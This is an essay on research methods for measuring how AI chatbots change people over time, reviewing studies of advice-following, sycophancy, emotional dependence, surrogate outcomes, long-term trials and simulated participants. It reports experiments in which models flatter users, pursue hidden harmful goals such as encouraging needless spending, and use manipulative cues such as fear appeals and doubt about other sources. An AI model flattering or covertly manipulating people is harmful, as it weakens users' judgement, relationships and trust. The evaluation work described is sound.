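Following advice is a stronger sign of influence than agreeing with it, but it does not show that the advice helped. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent returned two to three weeks later.

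By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Some of those who discussed a problem may have intended to see a doctor or update their CV anyway, so the difference does not measure how many people changed their plans because of the AI.

The advice brought no detectable benefit over talking about hobbies. On a score that combined several questionnaires, well-being was 0.09 points lower immediately after the personal conversations than after the hobby conversations, and 0.02 points lower at the follow-up (interval −0.07 to 0.04). Here the immediate measure was misleading in the other direction, because it showed a harm that did not last.

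People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, where the gap was if anything larger (0.17 compared with 0.11). Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better over the following weeks. A company that tracked only its own users could therefore wrongly credit its advice for the greater improvement among those who followed it.

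Giving the AI personal information raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and improved well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 points, but well-being was still no higher than in the hobby group. The average did not seem to mask harm to some participants, since between 6 and 8 per cent in each condition developed clinically relevant symptoms of anxiety or depression. However, a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and few participants were likely to have been in crisis.

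Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. The result for experienced users does not contradict the finding that frequent users resisted persuasion about conspiracy theories, because it compares how many people in each group followed the advice, not how much the AI changed what they did.

### Flattery and judgement

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned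 each person an AI that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| Outcome in the live conversations | Flattering AI compared with disapproving AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | 0.49 points lower |
| Rating of the AI's responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher |

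The feature that people rated highly also made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The pattern was the same in the two experiments with imaginary conflicts, where the effects on judgement were larger.

No group talked to a neutral AI, so these differences compare two opposite treatments. The researchers told one AI to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the article). The disapproving AI may therefore have caused much of the difference, by making people feel more guilty and enjoy the conversation less. The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange, so nobody knows whether the flattered participants went on to apologise less.

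The researchers report that the flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. However, they asked about objectivity only after the flattery, so perceived objectivity is not a moderator. A favourable attitude towards AI is a better candidate. In one of the experiments with imaginary conflicts, the flattery had a larger effect on how much people felt they were in the right if they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

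Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed the effects of flattery for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

Participants who used the flattering AI felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, a feeling that grew over the three weeks, and they found the AI more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so these weekly figures do not show whether flattering AI is worse for social satisfaction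 than no AI.

The researchers found no sign that the main effects were larger for people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. But they could have missed real differences in susceptibility. With about 340 people in each group, a difference would be easy to detect only if it were at least roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the average effects.

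In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful. Letting users choose would therefore not remove the problem.

### Personal conversations over a month

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to more use, or the other way round.

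The study assigned conversation topics at random, so their effects are easier to interpret. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. A single "harm" score would have hidden these opposite effects.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial of the same length with the same three kinds of topic. Participants said before and after the trial whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human or both. The researchers conclude that emotional support from AI shifts these preferences even when people did not choose to receive it. This measure of dependence is more useful than satisfaction, because a person can like a chatbot without wanting it to replace a friend.

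In a third month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). A further comparison suggests that the emotional conversations were not harmful. Relative to people who had talked to an AI only once, the emotional group was no different (0.01, interval −0.04 to 0.07), while the political group was 0.09 better off. This comparison is less secure than the first because the people with one conversation came from a separate study.

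Some changes come simply from using a chatbot repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. A random third used an AI that remembered earlier conversations, another third used one that had a profile of them, and the rest used one with no personal information. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how close people felt to the AI and how competent and useful they found it. A company that added a memory feature and then saw users feel closer to its AI could easily credit the feature with a change that would have happened anyway.

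### Predicting a long-term effect from short-term measures

Waiting a year for every result is slow, so researchers would like to predict long-term effects from early measurements, called surrogates. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang showed how to combine several surrogates into one prediction in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme, where employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

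The method needs two datasets. The first follows people for a long time and records their characteristics X, their short-term measurements S and the long-term outcome Y. It does not have to include the treatment. Researchers use it to estimate

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average long-term outcome of people with short-term measurements s and characteristics x. This prediction is the surrogate index.

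The second dataset is an experiment that has recorded only X and S so far. Researchers calculate the index for each participant and compare the groups:

predicted long-term effect = mean of h in the treatment group − mean of h in the control group.

The result is correct under three assumptions:

- **Random assignment.** The groups in the experiment differ at the start only by chance. A weaker version requires this only among people with the same X.
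- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same X and S, the treatment makes no further difference to Y. All of its long-term effect must pass through the short-term measurements.
- **Comparability.** The relationship between S and Y, given X, is the same in both datasets.

The surrogacy assumption is hardest to meet when satisfaction is the only surrogate. Suppose a company wants to know how a new chatbot will affect people's ability to spot false news a year later, as measured by a test taken without AI and scored out of 100. In the company's older data, the average score is 40 + 4 × satisfaction, with satisfaction rated on a seven-point scale. The new chatbot gives answers immediately instead of asking questions as the old one did. Users like this but get less practice.

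| | Old chatbot | New chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after a month | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Score predicted from satisfaction | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Unaided score after a month | 60 | 52.5 | −7.5 |
| True unaided score after a year | 60 | 54 | −6 |

The company predicts a gain of 4 points, but the chatbot causes a loss of 6. Satisfaction predicted skill in the older data because satisfied users happened to practise more. The new chatbot raises satisfaction but reduces practice, so that relationship no longer holds.

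Adding the unaided test after a month solves the problem in this example. Suppose that, in the older data, the score after a year is 12 + 0.8 × the score after a month, whatever the level of satisfaction. The index then falls from 60 to 54, and this fall matches the true effect. In practice, researchers cannot be sure that they have measured every route by which the treatment affects the long-term outcome, so they should choose surrogates by asking how the treatment might do harm as well as good.

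Comparability can also fail, even with good surrogates. People in 2024 may have had no chatbot at hand when they saw a false headline, and so kept practising their skills, while people with the same score today may never check a headline without one. The best test is to follow at least some experiments to the end and compare the predicted effects with the actual ones.

### What to measure instead

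A test of unaided performance should use new material, take place several days after the last use of the AI, and include a comparison group that practises without it. The delay helps distinguish lasting changes in skill from tiredness, and the comparison group shows how skill changes without the AI. Whether unaided skill matters depends on the task. Few people need to do long division without a calculator, but a person who cannot judge news without a chatbot depends on the chatbot's owner to keep its answers truthful.

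Dependence can also appear as a failure to reject bad suggestions. After five days of advice, participants in *Tailored to you* did a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The researchers told them that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Accepting the impossible uses would suggest over-reliance, which a rating of the AI's usefulness would not reveal.

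To measure later conduct, researchers can ask about particular acts instead of general improvement. A month after a conversation about a quarrel, they could ask whether the person apologised and, with permission, ask the other person too. They should ask the comparison group the same questions, since many quarrels end without help. Measuring conduct after people stop using the AI is also useful. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, compared a companion chatbot with word games and surveyed people again 28 days after the final interview.

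The range of sources people consult shows whether a chatbot has replaced other ways of finding out. Researchers can record it from browser data, with consent, or by giving people a question and watching where they look. A simple count can mislead, because someone who visits three sources may rely almost entirely on one. An alternative is the effective number of sources,

1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of a person's searches that go to source i. Someone who divides their searches 50, 25 and 25 per cent between three sources has an effective number of 2.7. If the shares become 90, 5 and 5 per cent, it falls to 1.2. A chatbot that links to many newspapers may still give its users a wide range of views, so the researchers also need to know whether people open the links.

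### Would people endorse the change if they knew how it happened?

Another test is to tell people exactly how an AI influenced them, correct anything false, and ask what they now believe. People who still hold a belief may have good reasons for it, but a belief they give up probably depended on the deception.

The debriefings in the conspiracy experiments come close to this. Costello and colleagues told people in the group where the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory that it might have misled them, and a second AI then rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this group's belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before any conversation. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10. In the fourth experiment, the debunking group also received corrections,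 and the effect of the first conversation survived in that group.

This suggests that the two changes in belief had different bases, but the correction was itself a conversation with a persuasive AI. Belief that ends below its starting point may reflect a second round of influence rather than the person's considered view. Some people might also reject a true conclusion because they are angry at having been deceived. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to receive only the disclosure, only the corrections or both, and asking everyone about their beliefs again after a few weeks.

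A deeper problem with endorsement is that influence can change the standards people use to judge it. The lower social satisfaction among people who talked to the flattering AI may be an example. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI led these people to expect more from friends and family. This explanation fits the finding that satisfaction was lower among people who felt almost as understood by the AI as by other people. However, the researchers did not randomise that feeling, so it may not be the cause.

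Suppose someone rates their friendships 6 out of 7 in January and 5 in March. Either the friends have become less supportive or the person now expects more. Two methods can help to tell these apart:

- **Rating the past again.** In March, the person also rates how their friendships were in January. If they now give January a 5, their standard has probably changed. But they may also remember January badly.
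- **Rating a fixed example.** Everyone reads the same description of a friend who listens but sometimes disagrees. If people who used the flattering AI rate this friend lower than the control group does, the AI has changed how they use the scale, since the friend in the description is the same.

Neither method can show which standard is right. After talking to an AI, one person may leave a controlling partner and another may drop a loyal but blunt friend, and both may say that they used to expect too little. Judging them by their old standards would count all growth as harm, but under their new standards an AI could succeed by making people approve of whatever it had done.

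Researchers can partly address this by asking people before the study what they hope for, such as keeping their friends or becoming better at spotting false news, and later measuring how far they got. They can then report the result by the standards people held before the study and by those they hold afterwards, and look more closely at cases where the two disagree. They can also ask people to judge the change after hearing the best case against it, since approval at that point is better evidence that they chose the change.

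### Experiments that last for months

A company can study long-term effects with a holdout group, a random set of users who do not receive a feature for a year or more. A service with 10 million users could withhold a new memory feature from 1 per cent of them, or 100,000 people. If it then surveyed 5,000 people from the holdout and 5,000 from the group given the feature, including people who had since stopped using the service, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 0.4 points on an outcome with a standard deviation of 20.

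Alternatively, if everyone must eventually receive the feature, the company can stagger its introduction by randomly choosing who gets it in January and who waits until July. Comparing the two groups at the end of June gives the effect of six months' use. Effects over longer periods are harder to estimate because nobody is left without the feature once the second group has it.

Comparing the second group with the first can hide a growing effect. Suppose the feature lowers unaided skill by 1 point for every month of use. Between July and the end of September, both groups' scores fall by 3 points, so a researcher who compared them would conclude that the feature had no effect. The second group has to be compared with people who have not yet started using the feature, or with a holdout group that never starts.

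Contamination occurs when people in the control group get something similar to the treatment elsewhere. Someone without a flattering chatbot in one app can easily find one in another. If regular use lowers a skill by 10 points, and 95 per cent of the treatment group and 40 per cent of the control group come to use a chatbot regularly, the measured difference is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points. Dividing this difference by 0.55 recovers the 10 points, under the same two assumptions as the complier effect in the basic income experiment. The study would need about three times as many participants to detect the effect as reliably as one in which everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group used a chatbot regularly.

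Researchers can record participants' use of other AI systems, but they cannot reasonably forbid it for a year. They also have to decide which effect they want to measure: 5.5 points is the effect one company can achieve by withholding its own chatbot while its rivals' remain available, whereas 10 points is closer to the effect of AI use itself. Contamination can also occur between people, for instance when friends share a chatbot's advice, so assigning whole schools or workplaces is sometimes better than assigning individuals.

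The model may also be updated during a study. If every group receives the update on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result is an average over two different treatments. Fixing the version avoids this, but means studying an old system. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in experiments that ran from January to April 2026. As a compromise, researchers can keep one random group on the old version and move another to the new one, making the update part of the experiment.

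### The ethics of causing lasting change

Harmful effects that last longer are more important to measure, but causing them is harder to justify. A good debriefing adds to the difficulty because it removes the effect that researchers want to follow. Costello and colleagues corrected false beliefs on the same day, so they could not find out how long those beliefs would have lasted. Leaving the beliefs uncorrected for six months would have answered the question but harmed the participants.

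Researchers can instead follow harmless or beneficial changes, such as correcting a misconception or teaching a skill. These may not last as long as harmful changes, so the results are only a rough guide to how long harmful changes last. Where people already use a product with a worrying feature, it may be better to remove the feature for a random half of volunteers. If a flattering chatbot weakens people's judgement, those who switch to a neutral version should recover, and the study exposes nobody to additional flattery. But the effect of removing a feature may differ from the effect of introducing it, particularly if some of the harm is permanent.

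Participants in a long study also need protection after they sign the consent form. In a pilot for *Tailored to you*, the researchers noticed the AI escalating the emotional content of some conversations, and changed its instructions before the main study. A year-long study would need checks for problems like this throughout, with rules set in advance for when to stop. Researchers should ask for consent again as the study goes on, but someone who has become attached to a chatbot may agree to continue because of the attachment. It therefore makes sense for someone outside the study to decide when a participant should stop, using limits the participant agreed to at the beginning.

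## Whether simulated users and automated judges can replace participants

Studies that follow many groups of people for months are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, so evaluators often use language models instead. A model can judge whether an AI's replies are manipulative, predict how far a person's belief will move, or play the part of the person. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, because a model may recognise a manipulative tactic without being able to react to it as a real person would.

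### Counting manipulative cues

In their public policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to check every AI reply for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear or guilt, blaming an out-group, false urgency, and casting doubt on other sources of information. The judge flagged at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions.

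Although the first version used cues more than three times as often, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. The largest gap was about 3 percentage points, in the share of opponents who changed sides. The confidence interval calculated from the published counts is about −3 to 9 points, so the instructions may have had a modest effect. Across policy, finance and health, 3 of the 12 comparisons between the two versions were significant.

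People were less likely to change their view when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or sowed doubt about other sources. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. An AI may appeal to fear more often when someone is already resisting, so these correlations do not show that appealing to fear makes people harder to persuade. Researchers would have to assign the cues at random to find out.

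The judge was reliable only on clear cases. It correctly classified 94.8 per cent of the examples that experts had labelled as clearly containing or clearly lacking a cue. On a harder set of mostly borderline replies, it matched the labels of ordinary people only 57.3 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a small sample of this harder set agreed slightly more with the judge than with the ordinary people, but both levels of agreement were close to chance. There may therefore be no settled answer for borderline replies.

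Counting cues is a poor way to estimate how much an AI persuades people, but it still directly measures how the AI behaves, which matters if manipulation is wrong even when it fails.

### Predicting belief change from a transcript

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether existing prompts for detecting manipulation could predict belief change. In the study, 1,035 British and American adults asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Each was randomly assigned to an AI with a harmful hidden goal (such as encouraging needless spending), a beneficial hidden goal, or no hidden goal. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

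GPT-4o then scored every transcript using the detection prompts. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change. That correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation, and the other eight were all between −0.05 and 0.04. This is a very weak result, even though some of the change was probably random movement in people's ratings that could not be detected from a transcript.

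Asking models directly for the person's final rating worked better. Four models read the transcript and the starting rating, and their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The average change was 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5, and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. These results only partly support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that models underestimate belief change.

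Shen and colleagues conclude that the content of a conversation contains information about belief change. However, part of the correlation could come from the starting rating, because of regression to the mean. If the starting and final ratings had the same spread and correlated at 0.7, a formula using only the starting rating would reach a correlation of 0.39 with the change. A model has to predict the change better than this formula to show that reading the conversation improves its predictions.

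The predictions were also imprecise for individuals. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everybody would give a typical error of about 22. GPT-4o's typical error was 20. The models could not make much use of the kind of information that researchers need to predict who is easier to persuade. Adding each person's demographics and personality raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 but slightly lowered GPT-4o's.

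### Playing the person

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a public test that uses simulated people. It covers 809 behaviours, some helpful, such as encouraging a user to think for themselves, and some harmful, such as fostering emotional dependence. For each behaviour, one model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user and covertly tries to draw out the failure being tested, and a judge decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten AI models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

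The tested models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of cases and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 per cent. Experts rated 81.4 per cent of sampled conversations as realistic, and the majority of an outside panel agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of cases. These checks support using the scores to measure how the models behave under pressure. MIT Media Lab explains that the scores do not directly measure effects on users or how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

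A test like this can still show whether an AI treats people differently, which is one possible reason its effects vary between them. The models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to give users small steps to try for themselves when the simulated user was a teenager than when it was an adult. This finding depends only on the AI's replies, but a model playing a teenager cannot show whether real teenagers and adults react differently to the same reply.

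Simulated users can also change how the AI behaves. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with a language model in place of the participant. The rate of manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when the AI was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it was not. The rate was still higher with the instructions than without them, but both rates more than doubled. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. They also note that simulation allowed them to prompt the AI more aggressively than would have been acceptable with people, which may explain some of the increase.

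Making simulated users write more like people does not necessarily make them behave like people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had models play people consulting an AI assistant about the board game Othello. Giving the models examples of real messages raised the similarity between their writing style and people's from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. The simulations reproduced two patterns from the human conversations but missed a third, which involved thinking aloud.

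*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides the most direct test for persuasion. It uses 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster. The models, of which GPT-5.5 did best, were wrong about 41 to 46 per cent of the replies, only slightly better than the error rate of about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

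The models made systematic errors, giving less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. New material made a reply more persuasive to people but less persuasive to the models. The models' judgments were also much closer to one another than to people's, so averaging several models would not remove their shared errors.

### Matching the average and missing the groups

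Simulated people do much better at predicting average effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the simulated results correlated with the actual ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

A simulation can predict the average persuasive effect accurately and still be wrong about each group. If, for example, half of people trust an AI, and it moves them by 12 points and everyone else by 4, the average effect is 8 points. A simulation that predicted 4 points for those who trust the AI and 12 for the rest would get that average right but be wrong about which group is persuaded more.

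*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three foreign policy experiments by giving GPT-4o profiles of real respondents. The simulated and human results agreed on the significance and direction of all three average effects. They also agreed on 91 (84 per cent) of 108 interactions between a treatment and a personal characteristic, but in all 91 cases neither result was significant. Six interactions were significant only among people and eleven only in the simulation.

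With 108 tests, about five would be significant by chance, so the six significant human results may also be noise rather than real differences that the simulation missed. The 84 per cent figure mostly reflects how few tests in either set were significant.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three LLMs to predict each person's answers in a dataset covering 59,508 people, 62 countries and 11 messages about climate change. The LLMs predicted answers nearly as accurately as simple regressions fitted to the human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. The estimated effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (a rank correlation of 0.10).

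Choosing the most realistic simulation could make estimates of persuasive effects less accurate. Li and Ji looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, which is all an evaluator could do before an experiment. That prompt increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. The models were small and mostly from 2024, so current models may do better, but an evaluator could not tell that from realistic answers alone.

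Fidelity can also differ between groups. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best simulator had a fidelity score of 0.85 for the whole sample but only 0.40 for conservatives. The second score is very uncertain (0.00 to 0.65) because it is based on 215 people. More information about each person can make simulations more accurate. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people based on earlier survey answers reproduced relationships that depended on three characteristics at once, which those based only on demographics missed. That study concerned attitudes to retirement rather than the effects of a message.

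### People who are too much alike

Simulated people's answers often vary less than real people's. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated samples understated variation and flattened or caricatured groups. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated answers about trust in health care clustered near the middle of the scale and had smaller standard deviations than real people's answers.

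Suppose an AI moves trusting people by 12 points and untrusting people by 4, but simulated people all react much like the average person, so the simulated trusting group moves by 8.5 points and the untrusting group by 7.5. The average effect is 8 points in both cases, but the gap between the groups shrinks from 8 points to 1. With 100,000 simulated people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 10, the margin of error for the gap would be only about 0.25 points. The researchers would be very confident that trust hardly matters, and adding more simulated people would increase their confidence without correcting the error.

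A model that caricatures people makes the opposite error and exaggerates the difference between groups. If it simulates everyone who trusts AI as gullible and everyone else as stubborn, the simulated effects might be 15 and 1, which also average 8. Researchers cannot correct the simulated difference simply by widening it, because it can be too small or too large.

Too little variation also makes effects expressed in standard deviations look larger, although nobody has moved any further.

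### Simulating first, then correcting with real people

Simulation is most defensible as a way to decide what to test. Researchers could simulate 200 combinations of prompt and subject, then run a human experiment on the 15 with the largest predicted effects and 15 chosen at random from the rest. The random ones are needed to find conditions whose effects the simulation underestimated. Human results can also improve the next round of simulation. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that training a model on some of a study's conditions improved its predictions for the others by 71 per cent.

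To combine the predictions with human data, researchers can use prediction-powered inference, which resembles much older methods from survey sampling. They start with a large pool of people whose characteristics they know, simulate the experiment for the whole pool, and run the real experiment on a random sample from it. The corrected effect is

H + λ(S_pool − S_sample).

H is the effect among the real participants, S_sample is the simulated effect for those same people, and S_pool is the simulated effect for the whole pool. The weight λ sets how much the predictions count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full).

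The bracket corrects for chance differences between the sample and the pool. If the sample happens to include many people whose views the model predicts will change a lot, S_sample will be higher than S_pool and the formula will lower the estimate. Because the sample is random, the bracket averages zero over repeated samples. Bad predictions therefore add noise to the estimate but do not bias it.

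The table applies the formula to the simulation that nearly erased the difference between trusting and untrusting people, with each group calculated separately and λ set to 1.

| | Trust AI | Do not trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated effect, whole pool | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Simulated effect, sampled people | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Real effect, sampled people | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Corrected effect | 12.0 | 4.0 |

For trusting people, the calculation is 12.4 + (8.5 − 8.9) = 12.0. The corrected gap is 8 points, compared with 1 point in the simulation alone. Nearly all of it comes from the real participants, and the simulation adjusts it only slightly.

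How much the predictions help depends on ρ, the correlation between people's actual answers and the model's predictions for them. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, show that, with the best choice of λ and a very large pool, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

1 − ρ².

If the correlation (ρ) is 0.7, 2,000 real participants with predictions give as much precision as about 3,900 without them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested simulated copies of particular people and found a highest correlation of only 0.26. At that level, 2,000 participants would give as much precision as about 2,140 without predictions. Most correlations were much lower, even where the average effects looked plausible.

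Zhu and colleagues found a similarly small benefit when they tried the correction on their own data. With a quarter of the human results, the average error was 0.086 using those results alone and 0.085 using the correction with a weight estimated from the data. Giving the predictions full weight raised the error to 0.100. When they deliberately sampled too many people of one kind, the correction reduced the error in only 41 per cent of trials and increased it on average, so simulation did not replace random sampling.

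Unless predictions become far better than in these tests, comparing groups will therefore take nearly as many participants as it does without simulation. The human sample also needs enough people from each group that matters. This is hardest for children and people in crisis, the groups that evaluators have most reason to simulate.

Long-term effects are also hard to simulate, because a model can play someone a month after a conversation but has not spent that month forgetting the argument or hearing the other side from friends. Researchers need to follow real participants for a year to correct a prediction about the effect after a year, so simulation may reduce the number of participants they need but does not shorten the study.
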